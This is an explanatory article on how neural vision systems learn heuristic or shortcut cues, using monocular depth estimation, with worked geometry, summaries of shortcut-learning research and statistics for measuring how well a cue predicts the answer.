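# How to find and explain the heuristic cues that neural vision systems learn

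## What a visual cue is, and when it rests on geometry

A visual cue is a measurable property of an image that carries information about something the image does not record directly. A car's vertical position in a photograph is a cue to its distance, and a green background is a cue that the animal in front of it may be a cow. Neural networks, which are programs fitted to many examples rather than written rule by rule, learn such cues during training, and usually nobody chooses which ones. Some cues work because of optics or geometry. Others only happened to accompany the right answer in the training images, and a model that relies on them can score well for a long time before it fails on images from a new camera or place.

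Distance is a convenient quantity for studying visual cues. Monocular depth estimation is the task of estimating, from a single image, the distance to each visible point. Geometry gives the correct answer and the conditions under which it holds, so researchers can compare what a network does with what it would have to do to be right.

### One image, many scenes

A camera maps a three-dimensional world onto a flat sensor. Every point along one line of sight lands on the same spot in the image, so the image does not record distance along that line. A car 1.5 m tall at 20 m and a perfect scale model 15 cm tall at 2 m produce the same outline. If the road, the trees and the camera's height above the ground also shrink by a factor of ten, the whole photograph stays the same, apart from focus. Sedgwick (2021), in *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"*, traces this formulation of the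 problem to Descartes. In the simplest case, where a person looks with one eye at a point of light in empty space, the perceived distance is almost unrelated to the true distance.

Some further fact about the scene has to make up for what projection loses. The American psychologist James J. Gibson, who studied how pilots land aircraft during the Second World War, pointed out that people stand on (or fly above) a ground surface that stretches to the horizon, and that each place on that surface has its own place in the image. He argued that projection therefore loses nothing for points on the ground. For this reason he disliked the word "cue", which suggests guesswork, and preferred to speak of the structure that surfaces give to light. His argument is sound for the ground itself, but it requires that there be a ground and that the object of interest rest on it, which a traffic light or a flying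 bird does not.

### The pinhole camera and two formulas for distance

The simplest model of a camera is a pinhole: all light passes through one point and falls on a flat image plane at a distance f from it. This f is the focal length, and expressing it in pixels allows direct comparison with measurements in the image. An object of real height H at distance Z forms one triangle with the pinhole, and its image of height h forms a smaller triangle of the same shape. The sides are in proportion, so h/f = H/Z, which gives the distance from apparent size:

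Z = fH/h

The other formula uses the ground contact point, the image point where an object meets the ground. Let Y be the camera's height above the ground and y the contact point's position in the image, counted in pixels downward from the centre. If the camera looks straight ahead, the contact point lies a distance Y below the camera's axis, and the same triangles give y/f = Y/Z. Tilting the camera slides the picture up or down. For small tilts every row moves by nearly the same amount, including the horizon level yh, the row at which a flat ground plane would vanish. Subtracting yh takes the tilt out again:

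Z = fY/(y - yh)

If a camera with f = 720 px is mounted 1.65 m above the road, and a car's tyres meet the road 59.4 px below the horizon, the car is at Z = 720 × 1.65 / 59.4 = 20 m. At 40 m the contact point would be 29.7 px below the horizon, because doubling the distance halves the gap. The small-tilt approximation introduces very little error here. With the camera pitched down by two degrees, the formula gives about 20.03 m.

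*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon) gives both formulas for road scenes, and they depend on different conditions. The apparent-size formula works whether or not the road is flat and wherever the camera points, but it requires the focal length and the object's true size, so the system has to identify the object. A van 2 m tall at 20 m has an image 72 px high, and a system that mistakes it for a car 1.5 m tall will place it at 15 m. The contact-point formula does not use the object's true height H, so it works for a refrigerator as well as for a car. But it requires flat ground, an object that touches the ground, and a camera whose height and tilt are known.

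People can use the same geometry. According to *The Importance of Postural Cues for Determining Eye Height*, Sedgwick proposed that an observer can find the distance to an object on the ground by dividing eye height by the tangent of the object's angle below the horizon. This is the contact-point formula with an eye in place of the camera. In the example above, the angle is about 4.7 degrees.

Setting the two formulas equal removes the focal length and the distance, leaving h/(y - yh) = H/Y. A car 1.5 m tall at 20 m has an image 54 px high, and 54/59.4 is the same ratio as 1.5/1.65. The horizon line therefore cuts every object standing on the ground at the height of the observer's eye. *Estimation of the Horizon in Photographed Outdoor Scenes by Human and Machine* describes this as the horizon-ratio relation. The equation also means that size and position give the same distance in an ordinary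 photograph of a flat road, so a network's accuracy on such photographs cannot show which of them it uses.

### The pictorial cues, and how far each can be trusted

Research on human vision offers a list of candidate cues. In 1950 Gibson listed eight varieties of perspective, including binocular and motion perspective, which a single still image cannot contain. To identify the cues typically found in one picture, van Dijk and de Croon drew on Gibson and later reviews, including one from 1995 by James Cutting and Peter Vishton.

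| Cue | Regularity behind it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | Objects on the ground appear higher, and closer to the horizon, the farther away they are | Needs contact with the ground, and the camera's height and tilt |
| Apparent size | Farther objects look smaller | Needs the true size |
| Occlusion | Nearer objects cover those behind them | Gives order, without distance |
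| Texture density | The grain of a surface looks finer farther away | Needs visible texture and enough resolution |
| Linear perspective | Parallel lines converge | Needs lines that really are parallel |
| Shading and illumination | Surfaces look brighter when they face the light, usually assumed to come from above | Mostly gives shape within a surface |
| Focus blur | Objects off the focal plane look blurred | The object may be in front of the plane or behind it |
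| Aerial perspective | Very distant things lose contrast and turn bluish | Takes kilometres to appear |

For KITTI, a widely used collection of road images taken from a car, van Dijk and de Croon expected only position and apparent size to matter much. The images have too little resolution for texture or blur to help, the distances are too short for haze, and the other cues give little information about how far away an obstacle is. The importance of position might have surprised Gibson, who, as Sedgwick notes, gave the full status of a "stimulus" to five of the eight varieties and placed relative upward location among the three lesser ones.

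Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, defined the ecological validity of a cue as its correlation with the real property it indicates, taken over a representative sample of the situations an organism meets. Brunswik's student Stanford Seidner estimated this for distance cues. In 75 instances from 12 magazine pictures, Seidner first found a correlation of about 0.6 between height in the picture and real distance. Seidner then used a better sample of 30 photographs of one person's daily routine, with distances measured on the spot for 20 random points in each. The correlation fell to 0.41, and to 0.21 when Seidner left out points in the sky.

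That is low for a cue with an exact formula because the formula applies to ground contact points, and random points in a photograph also fall on walls, treetops and tabletops. In the same photographs, brightness had a correlation of 0.39 with distance, but this became slightly negative (-0.06) when the sky was excluded. Nearly all of brightness's apparent value came from the sky being bright and far away. A cue's validity therefore depends on the set of images, and it can disappear when the set changes.

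Apparent size also did poorly by this measure. Brunswik had an assistant stop a student at random moments of the day and record whatever object the student was attending to. Over 93 such objects, the correlation between image size and distance was 0.08. For the 59 objects larger than 10 cm it was -0.34, which is in the expected direction but weak. Everyday objects vary in real size by a factor of up to 100,000, so an object's image size is not much help in judging its distance unless the viewer knows what the object is. Image size is a much better cue for cars on a road, because they vary far less in real size.

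Brunswik thought perception could still work with weak cues, because an organism can use several that substitute for one another. A well-adapted organism gives the most weight to the cues with the highest validity. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) quotes him describing perception as relying on regularities of limited range, "saving on complexity and time at the expense of dependability." Heuristics fit this description, and the savings explain why a sensible system might use them.

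People use cues that rest on geometry. *Direct manipulation of perceived angular declination affects perceived size and distance* reports that optically changing the angle at which people look down at an object distorts their judgments of its distance, and of its size by a matching amount. People also learn cues that have no basis in geometry. Brunswik recounts experiments by Holaday and Eissler in which volunteers compared a near object, always on the same side, with a far one. In some series the volunteers viewed the scene through a camera that swapped the sides. Their size judgments then fell to an average of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means following the real size and 0 means following the size of the image in the eye. Ordinary photographs do not have this effect. Brunswik concluded that these people had accidentally learned to use left and right as a depth cue from the layout of the laboratory.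 However, a related illusion in Eissler's control trials was slight and faded quickly.

A vision system can therefore rely on a heuristic without being defective, but it is useful to know when the heuristic will fail.

### Principled and heuristic cues

A cue is principled if its link to the answer follows from optics or geometry under stated conditions, and the system using it represents or checks those conditions. A cue is heuristic if a model uses it because it predicted the answer in training, without representing the conditions under which it holds. Both definitions depend on the system as well as the cue, so the same cue can be principled in one system and heuristic in another.

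Vertical position, the use of an object's height in the image as a sign of its distance, can be derived from geometry. The formula uses the camera's focal length, its height above the road and the position of the horizon. If a network trains only on images from one camera bolted to one car on level roads, the first two never change and the horizon hardly moves, so the formula reduces to a fixed curve from image row to distance. The network can learn that curve from examples without representing the horizon. On this car, its answers will match those of a program that locates the horizon and calculates the distance, but the two will differ if the camera tilts. Van Dijk and de Croon found that four published depth networks rely on vertical position and only partly register changes in camera tilt. On these definitions, the networks use a cue that has a geometric derivation, but use it in a largely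 heuristic way.

Distance can also be derived from apparent size if the object's real size is known. A network that recognises a car and applies a typical car height meets this condition only approximately, because it uses an average for the class. That average is reliable for family cars but poor for pedal cars and lorries. How well a network uses the cue also depends on its training images. In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation*, Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues (2023) made 23,800 images of black cylinders on a white background, with relative size as the only cue, and tested depth networks from around 2018 to 2020 on them. Accuracy averaged about 77 percent. The DenseDepth network did well when trained on indoor scenes but was among the worst when trained on road scenes. The cylinders look like nothing in either training set, so the results probably reflect both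 whether a network has learned the cue and whether it copes with unfamiliar images.

The dark shadow under a car is harder to classify. It has a physical cause, since the car blocks light from above, and it lies close to where the tyres meet the road, which is the point the distance formula needs. One could state its conditions as a solid object near the ground, light from overhead, and a road surface brighter than the shadow. A network that treats any dark band on the road as the foot of an obstacle represents none of this, so it uses the shadow as a heuristic, even though physics explains why the cue works as often as it does.

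JPEG quality is a cue that doesn't rest on geometry at all. JPEG is a file format that saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves a faint pattern in the pixels that varies with the strength of the compression. The pattern has no optical connection to what was in front of the lens, but it would predict a category if that category's photographs came from a website that compresses heavily. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token that staff place at the edge of the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. For a program whose job is to work out how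 somebody saved a file, however, compression patterns are the right evidence.

The distinction is one of degree, and it depends largely on how the cue is used. Three programs could all estimate distance from vertical position. The first uses a fixed table to convert image rows to metres. The second finds the horizon in each image before calculating. The third also checks whether the road is flat and reports low confidence when it is not. All three use the same cue, but each accounts for more of the conditions it depends on than the one before. No program checks all of these conditions, and neither do people. Van Dijk and de Croon cite experiments with prism glasses in which people measured the angle to an object from where they expected the horizon to be, rather than from the visible horizon.

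### Shortcuts and spurious features

Two related terms are common in the literature, and neither means quite the same as "heuristic cue". Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In their example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the pictures by at least three features, which are the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made the same way, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects to other corners, the network's accuracy fell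 to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

The moved objects are a case of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training images and the images it meets in use. A shortcut is a heuristic cue that scores well on data like the training data but fails on data where the intended solution would still work. The definition requires that the intended solution still work because some shifts defeat every method. A depth network that fails in dense fog, for example, has not necessarily taken a shortcut. Some heuristic cues never become shortcuts. A fixed table that maps image row to distance may work for years on a camera fixed to the wall of a warehouse with a flat floor. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which solution counts as intended depends on who is judging. This is less of a problem for depth estimation than for most tasks, because the true distance is measurable.

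"Spurious" is a looser word. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a common cause, without a causal link between the variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious if it seemed irrelevant to the task, failed to carry over to new data, differed from what a human would use, or did harm. A correlation can be spurious by one definition but not by another. In Bell and Wang's example, neither tides nor moonlight causes the other, since the moon's phase drives both, but the brightness of the night would still predict the tide fairly well. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can improve a regression model's performance on data like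 its training data.

According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a shortcut appears when a model bases its decision on a spurious correlation. This description fits JPEG quality and the hospital token, but it fits vertical position poorly. A car's distance helps determine where its tyres appear in the image, so the correlation is causal by any ordinary standard. Yet a network that relies on it can still be wrong by many metres if the camera tilts. A search limited to non-causal features would miss this cue.

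## Why training settles on heuristic cues

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an image into an answer, to lower a loss. The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on the training images. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, changes the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The calculation doesn't consider why a cue predicts the answer, so the network can learn any cue that predicts it consistently across the training images.

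For the camera bolted to one car on level roads, a fixed table that converts image rows to metres therefore has the same loss as a rule that finds the horizon and uses it to calculate distance. If the camera tilts in one training image out of fifty, the horizon rule has a slightly lower loss, but the table still achieves most of the possible reduction in loss. Which rule the network learns then depends on the network, the training method and the mix of images. Since about 2020, researchers have made some progress in predicting this before testing the model.

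### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue alone gives the right answer in a given set of images. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the image, regardless of its predictivity. The researchers built artificial datasets to vary the two properties independently.

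Each example has a label y, either +1 or -1, and two hidden numbers, a core cue zc and a shortcut cue zs. The hidden numbers follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on yμc and yμs. The sign of each number is a guess at the label, and the guess is right more often when μ is larger. A predictivity of 0.90 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04. The network receives only a list of 100 numbers that mixes the two cues:

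x = αs ws zs + αc wc zc

Here ws and wc are fixed random directions of length 1, and αs and αc are amplification factors. Raising αs is like copying the shortcut into more pixels or increasing its contrast. It does not change how well the shortcut predicts the label.

Even an ideal classifier makes some use of the weaker cue, because two noisy cues together are usually better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier, which they find by linear discriminant analysis. They feed the trained network 900 evenly spaced combinations of zs and zc. Its reliance on the shortcut is how closely its answers follow the sign of zs, minus how closely they follow the sign of zc. The shortcut bias is then

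bias = reliance of the model - reliance of the optimal classifier

The noise in the two cues had a correlation of 0.6. With a predictivity of 0.90 for the core cue and 0.85 for the shortcut, the optimal classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Amplification does not affect this result because the classifier can divide it out, but the trained networks did not do so. When the cues were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With 64 times the amplification, a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 could displace a core cue of 0.90.

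Hermann and colleagues found little of this bias toward the shortcut in linear networks. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and it grew as they added layers. It also grew when they passed the core cue through several nonlinear transformations and left the shortcut untransformed.

They then repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. The size of each shape determined how available its cue was. When the cues were equally predictive, ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, relied more on the circle as it grew from one to five times the area of the square. When the circle was four times as large, the network favoured it even if it was the less predictive cue. This may help explain why networks often use the background, which usually covers more pixels than the object.

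The same pattern appeared in photographs of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, where ResNet-18 used the background more than its predictivity justified. Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour, none of which changed the background's predictivity. With each change, the network classified more birds correctly against mismatched scenes.

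Hermann and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. A very wide network behaves approximately like kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs. They measure how sensitive such a network's output is to the amplification of each cue. They prove that the two sensitivities are always equal in a two-layer linear network. In a two-layer network of ReLUs (units that pass positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero), the output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product αμ. For predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the output is more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times that of the more predictive cue.

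The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The difference between the two sensitivities first appears in the ninth derivative, so it could be very small. The proof also assumes that the noise is small and replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a result about two-layer networks. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

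### Simplicity bias

Other things besides amplification and pixel area make a cue easy to learn. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation always varied together, so each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on pictures in which these features no longer varied together.

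Three quite different designs, a plain feed-forward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, all relied on colour. The ResNet also made a little use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was not among the cues, scale took its place. On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. The order hardly changed between random starting points, so it seems to come mostly from the cues themselves.

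Scimeca and colleagues measured the complexity of each cue by finding the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels from it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet favoured the cues in the same order. The tendency of networks to learn simple rules before complex ones is called simplicity bias. Scimeca and colleagues explain it by the number of weight settings that produce each rule. An earlier theoretical result is that random weights encode a function f with probability at most about 2^(-aK(f)+b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If simple rules occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

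Colour also tends to account for much of the variation between pictures, which suggests another explanation. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks first learn the features with the greatest variance in the raw data. In its test on red and green handwritten digits, colour accounted for 25.4 percent of the variance. These experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because colour was both simple and a large source of variance. A test using large, high-contrast shapes with a faint tint would separate them, since the tint is simple but contributes little variance. If the network learned the tint first, that would favour the simplicity explanation.

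Both explanations suggest that a depth network will rely on vertical position. Mapping image rows to distances in metres takes only a simple function, and it applies to every part of the road surface. Rules based on apparent size or the horizon are more complex.

### The compression account

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn simplicity bias into a prediction about the amount of training data. They treat learning as compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of N images to a receiver who already has the images. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the labels, and then send corrections where its predictions are poor. A complex model takes more bits to describe but needs fewer corrections. On this account, a learner chooses the model with the lowest total:

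total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the model. D is the average number of extra bits per image that the model's predictions require compared with the best possible predictions. Since L is counted once and D is counted for every image, simple models need the fewest total bits on small datasets and accurate models need the fewest on large ones.

The crossover between a spurious model and a robust one is the value of N at which their totals are equal:

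L_spur + N × D_spur = L_robust + N × D_robust

N* = (L_robust - L_spur)/(D_spur - D_robust)

If the robust model takes 50,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per image, then N* = 50,000/0.05, or one million images. With fewer images, the shortcut gives the shorter description.

The saving per image matters as much as the number of images. Suppose a fixed table from rows to metres needs one extra bit only for images where the camera is tilted. A saving of 0.05 bits per image then corresponds to tilt in 5 percent of the images. If 10 percent are tilted, the saving doubles and the crossover drops to 500,000 images. If none are, the saving is zero and no amount of data will favour the horizon rule. Adding a modest number of images from a tilted camera would therefore do more to favour the horizon rule than adding another million from the same level road.

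More data can also make a model less robust. A complex but unreliable cue may predict the training labels better than the robust rule does, and with enough images the bits it saves on the labels will exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. A faint pattern that identifies the camera is a plausible example. If such a cue takes 400,000 more bits to describe than the robust model and saves a further 0.02 bits per image, it gives the shortest total description beyond 20 million images. The robust model then gives the shortest total only between one million and 20 million images. If the complex cue took only 10,000 more bits to describe, it would overtake the robust model at 500,000 images, before the robust model had overtaken the shortcut, and the robust model would never give the shortest total.

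Marty and colleagues tested the account on coloured handwritten digits, with a small network that had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer and its colour gave it 75 percent of the time. The network relied on colour when it had few training images and on shape when it had more. In another version, shape was right only 85 percent of the time and colour alone was useless. A column of pixels at the right-hand edge carried one of 100 patterns, each showing how to interpret the colour, so a network that memorised the patterns could do better than one that relied on shape. The network relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, and less at larger sizes as it learned the patterns.

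Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points were strongly correlated (0.976). The predictions relied on measurements from training networks as well as on the images. To estimate L for a cue, Marty and colleagues train networks on growing amounts of data in which only that cue is informative, and add up the extra prediction error before the network has fully learned it. A "simple" cue is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The result shows that how quickly a network learns each cue separately predicts which one it will use when both are present. This is useful for predicting a model's behavior, but it does not explain why some cues are quick to learn.

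The theory also assumes that each model uses only one cue, so it predicts sudden switches between cues. The real networks switched gradually and used a mix of cues near the crossover.

### What gradient descent learns first

The compression account compares finished models, so it does not describe how a network gets from one rule to another, and the path can matter. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the weights of a two-layer ReLU network step by step under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

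Each example in their model is a string of d numbers, each either +1 or -1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them to learn the rule. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, which are the counterexamples.

The shortcut correlates with the label by itself, so the first gradient steps already push the weights towards it. They push the weights towards the XOR signal less, by a factor of about the square root of d. Both signals grow exponentially in this early phase, but the shortcut starts far ahead and soon determines nearly every answer. Once the network classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the XOR signal almost stops growing. LaBonte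 and Muthukumar prove that accuracy then approaches 100 percent on ordinary examples and zero on counterexamples. This happens even when the training data would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The proof of this last part requires counterexamples to become vanishingly rare as d grows. Simulations with constant λ are more hopeful. The shortcut grows too large, errors on the counterexamples shrink it, and some units begin to learn XOR. The network ends up with separate groups of units for the two rules, and the shortcut never disappears completely.

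In a simplified model with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the XOR signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 - λ) ln((1 - λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of examples that are counterexamples. The rate is about 0.40 when 10 percent of the examples are counterexamples and 0.09 when 1 percent are, so cutting the counterexamples by a factor of ten makes the signal grow about four times more slowly. Distance estimation is similar in that the correct rule has to combine two quantities, the contact point and the horizon, and images from a tilted camera serve as the counterexamples. It differs from an XOR problem in that the image row is informative by itself.

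If the shortcut's head start matters so much, making the cue unreliable early in training might reduce reliance on it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlaid textures on photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the label. They then tested the networks on images where the texture and the object indicated different labels. The networks chose the texture's label for 7 percent of these images when the match rate in early training was 10 percent, which is chance for ten classes, and for 75 percent of them when the early match rate was 75 percent.

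The benefit did not last when Park and colleagues then trained the networks on images where texture was highly predictive. After one pass through these images, the networks that had started with uninformative textures followed the texture 83 percent of the time, and after 48 passes all the networks did so every time. Degrading the early images also did not help when the texture still matched the label. Similarly, fine-tuning a depth network on images from one fixed camera could remove the advantage it gained from first training on many cameras.

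The optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight changes, also affects which cues a network learns, but the evidence is mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, a popular optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. A two-layer network learned to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2, using training images with a small patch in the corner whose colour always matched the class. On test images with the wrong patch colour, the network trained with Adam was 86 percent accurate, and the one trained with SGD was 66.6 percent accurate. The SGD network also agreed more often with a simple linear model, which suggests it learned a simpler rule.

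Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found the opposite in some cases. Muon is a newer optimiser that makes its updates equally large in every direction of a weight matrix. In their experiments, SGD learned features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learned them together. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position revealed the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature, and SGD relied on the pixel less than Muon did. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned it first and did worse than Muon. The same explanation would fit the Adam result if the coloured patch was the stronger feature there, although neither experiment tests this.

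An optimiser that learns the strongest feature first therefore helps when the intended cue is the strongest and hurts when the shortcut is. These experiments used small networks and simple images, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens at larger scale. Changing the optimiser is unlikely to remove the problem, since Hermann and colleagues found shortcut bias with both SGD and Adam.

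### Where the accounts disagree

All of these accounts predict that a depth network trained on images from one fixed camera will learn early in training to use vertical position as a cue. They differ on what would make it stop relying on that cue.

If the compression account is right, the crossover depends on the number of distinct images, and further training on the same images should not move it. In the XOR analysis, the number of training steps matters because the signal takes time to recover. LaBonte and Muthukumar's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every batch in their setting contains new examples, so longer training always means more data. One could test this by fixing the set of images and the share taken with a tilted camera, then training for much longer than usual. If errors on the tilted images kept falling long after the network had stopped improving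 on the level ones, training time would matter even without new images.

The compression account also has trouble explaining the effect of amplification. Making a cue 64 times stronger barely changes the length of the rule that uses it, yet it can change which cue a network learns. Marty and colleagues can accommodate this because their measure of L depends on the network, and a network may learn an amplified cue from fewer examples. But then L includes availability, so it cannot explain availability. A useful experiment would be to change a cue's contrast while keeping its rule and predictivity the same, measure L again, and check whether the crossover moved by the predicted amount.

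### How a convolutional network can know where it is looking

Convolutional networks can use an object's vertical position as a cue because they have information about absolute position, much of which comes from the image borders. The filters alone do not provide this information, because a convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, and a filter that detects a tyre gives the same response wherever the tyre is.

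A filter three pixels wide needs a neighbour on each side, and a pixel at the edge lacks one. The usual solution is zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros. If a filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours, and every pixel in a line equals 1, the output begins 2, 3, 3, 3, because one of the first pixel's neighbours is a padded zero. Applying the same filter again gives 5, 8, 9, 9, and a third time gives 13, 22, 26, 27. Each layer carries information about the border one pixel further in, so after three layers the first four positions all have different values, even though the original pixels were identical.

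In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether real networks contain information about position. They froze the weights of two networks trained to classify photographs, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained one small additional layer, without padding, to predict each location's vertical position from the networks' internal activations. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.82 for VGG16 and 0.95 for ResNet-152. On completely black images, which contain no visual hint of position, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.98. When the small layer was applied directly to the photographs, the correlation was only 0.13.

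In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found that zero padding supplies more position information than padding that repeats or mirrors the edge of the image, and that networks trained without padding do not encode position. Deeper layers contained more position information, as the example with the line of pixels would suggest. In VGG16, the correlation for horizontal position rose from 0.10 in the first block of layers to 0.66 in the fifth. Position information helped with some tasks, such as labelling the regions of a scene, but could hurt where location should be irrelevant, as in recognising textures.

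A network may also get position information from sources other than zero padding. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) reports that a network that predicts how objects move could obtain position only with zero padding when the input was constant, but with every type of padding when the input values differed from place to place. Road photographs also vary from place to place in a regular way, with sky at the top and the nearest road at the bottom. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, usually receive the position of each patch directly.

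Not all depth networks use zero padding. *CCDepth* (2024) describes one that performed much better with mirrored padding, because zeros distorted its depth estimates near the border. Switching to mirrored padding would probably not stop a network from using vertical position, since it could still infer that position from the layout of the scene. A network can also contain position information without using it to judge distance, so testing for that use requires changing an object's vertical position while keeping its other cues the same.

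## Listing candidate cues and measuring what they predict

To investigate a trained model, researchers first list every cue that could produce its answers, then measure how well each one predicts the answer in the training images. Most of this work needs only the data and takes less effort than experiments on the model. The list limits what those experiments can find, because researchers test only for cues that are on it.

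### Where candidate cues come from

Research on human vision is a good starting point for listing depth cues, because psychologists have studied them for decades. Van Dijk and de Croon built their list for road scenes this way. The method misses cues that people cannot see or have no use for, such as JPEG quality or the make of the camera.

The way the data were collected suggests other candidates. An investigator can ask where each group of images came from, what equipment took them, and what happened to the files afterwards. Any difference that correlates with the answer goes on the list. For road images, the investigator would ask whether they all came from one car, how high its camera was, and whether it ever drove on a slope. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists candidates for medical images, including arrows that point at the abnormality, manufacturers' names, markers for portable X-ray machines,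 and the image borders, resolution or compression typical of one institution.

This method depends on good records and on somebody noticing the difference. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to tell which department of a hospital had taken a chest X-ray. It made no errors on 6,254 test images. They then looked through the images by hand, and only then discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital stored one department's images with black and white reversed.

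Automatic methods can find cues that nobody thought of. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare three networks on the same image: the model under investigation, a network that predicts a suspect attribute such as the background or a patient's sex, and a reference network that predicts the original target after training on data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. For each network they compute an attribution map, which marks the pixels credited with its output, and rank the squares of a grid over the map. They then use regression to remove whatever the reference network's ranking explains. Squares where the investigated model still matches the attribute network are candidate shortcut regions.

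Achara and colleagues then group images with similar maps, because a single average map would hide a cue that appears in only some of the images. The groups differ in location and error rate, which helps an investigator decide where to look first. However, the investigator has to name the attribute in advance, and the maps can't isolate a region when the cue is a compression pattern that covers the whole image.

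*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) finds candidate cues using only a classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the picture for a chosen class. The language model then revises the description based on whether the score rose and how far it still has to rise. After many rounds, words that recur in high-scoring descriptions become the candidate cues. For example, if "bamboo" raises the score for a bird species, the classifier may be using the background. The method is likely to miss cues that have no everyday name or that the generator cannot draw.

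### Two measures of association

Suppose a training set has two classes of 500 images each, and every image has either high or low JPEG quality:

| | High quality | Low quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Class B | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A cue-only baseline predicts the answer from one cue alone. The best rule here is to answer A for high quality and B for low quality. It is right for 600 of the 1,000 images (300 of each quality), or 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

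Cramér's V measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares each count with the count one would expect if class and quality were unrelated, which is 250 in every cell of this table:

χ² = sum of (observed - expected)²/expected = 4 × 50²/250 = 40

V = √(χ²/(n(k - 1))) = √(40/1,000) = 0.2

Here n is the number of images, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

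When both classes and both quality levels are equally common, the baseline's accuracy is 50 percent plus half of V, so either measure can be calculated from the other. This no longer holds when one class is rare. Suppose class A has 100 images and class B has 900, with high quality still making up 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B. The best guess is now B at either quality level, so the baseline scores 90 percent with or without the cue, even though V is 0.12.

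The area under the curve (AUC), a ranking score, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a random image from class A ranks above a random image from class B, with ties counting as half. Ranking by JPEG quality gives an AUC of 0.60 for both sets of images.

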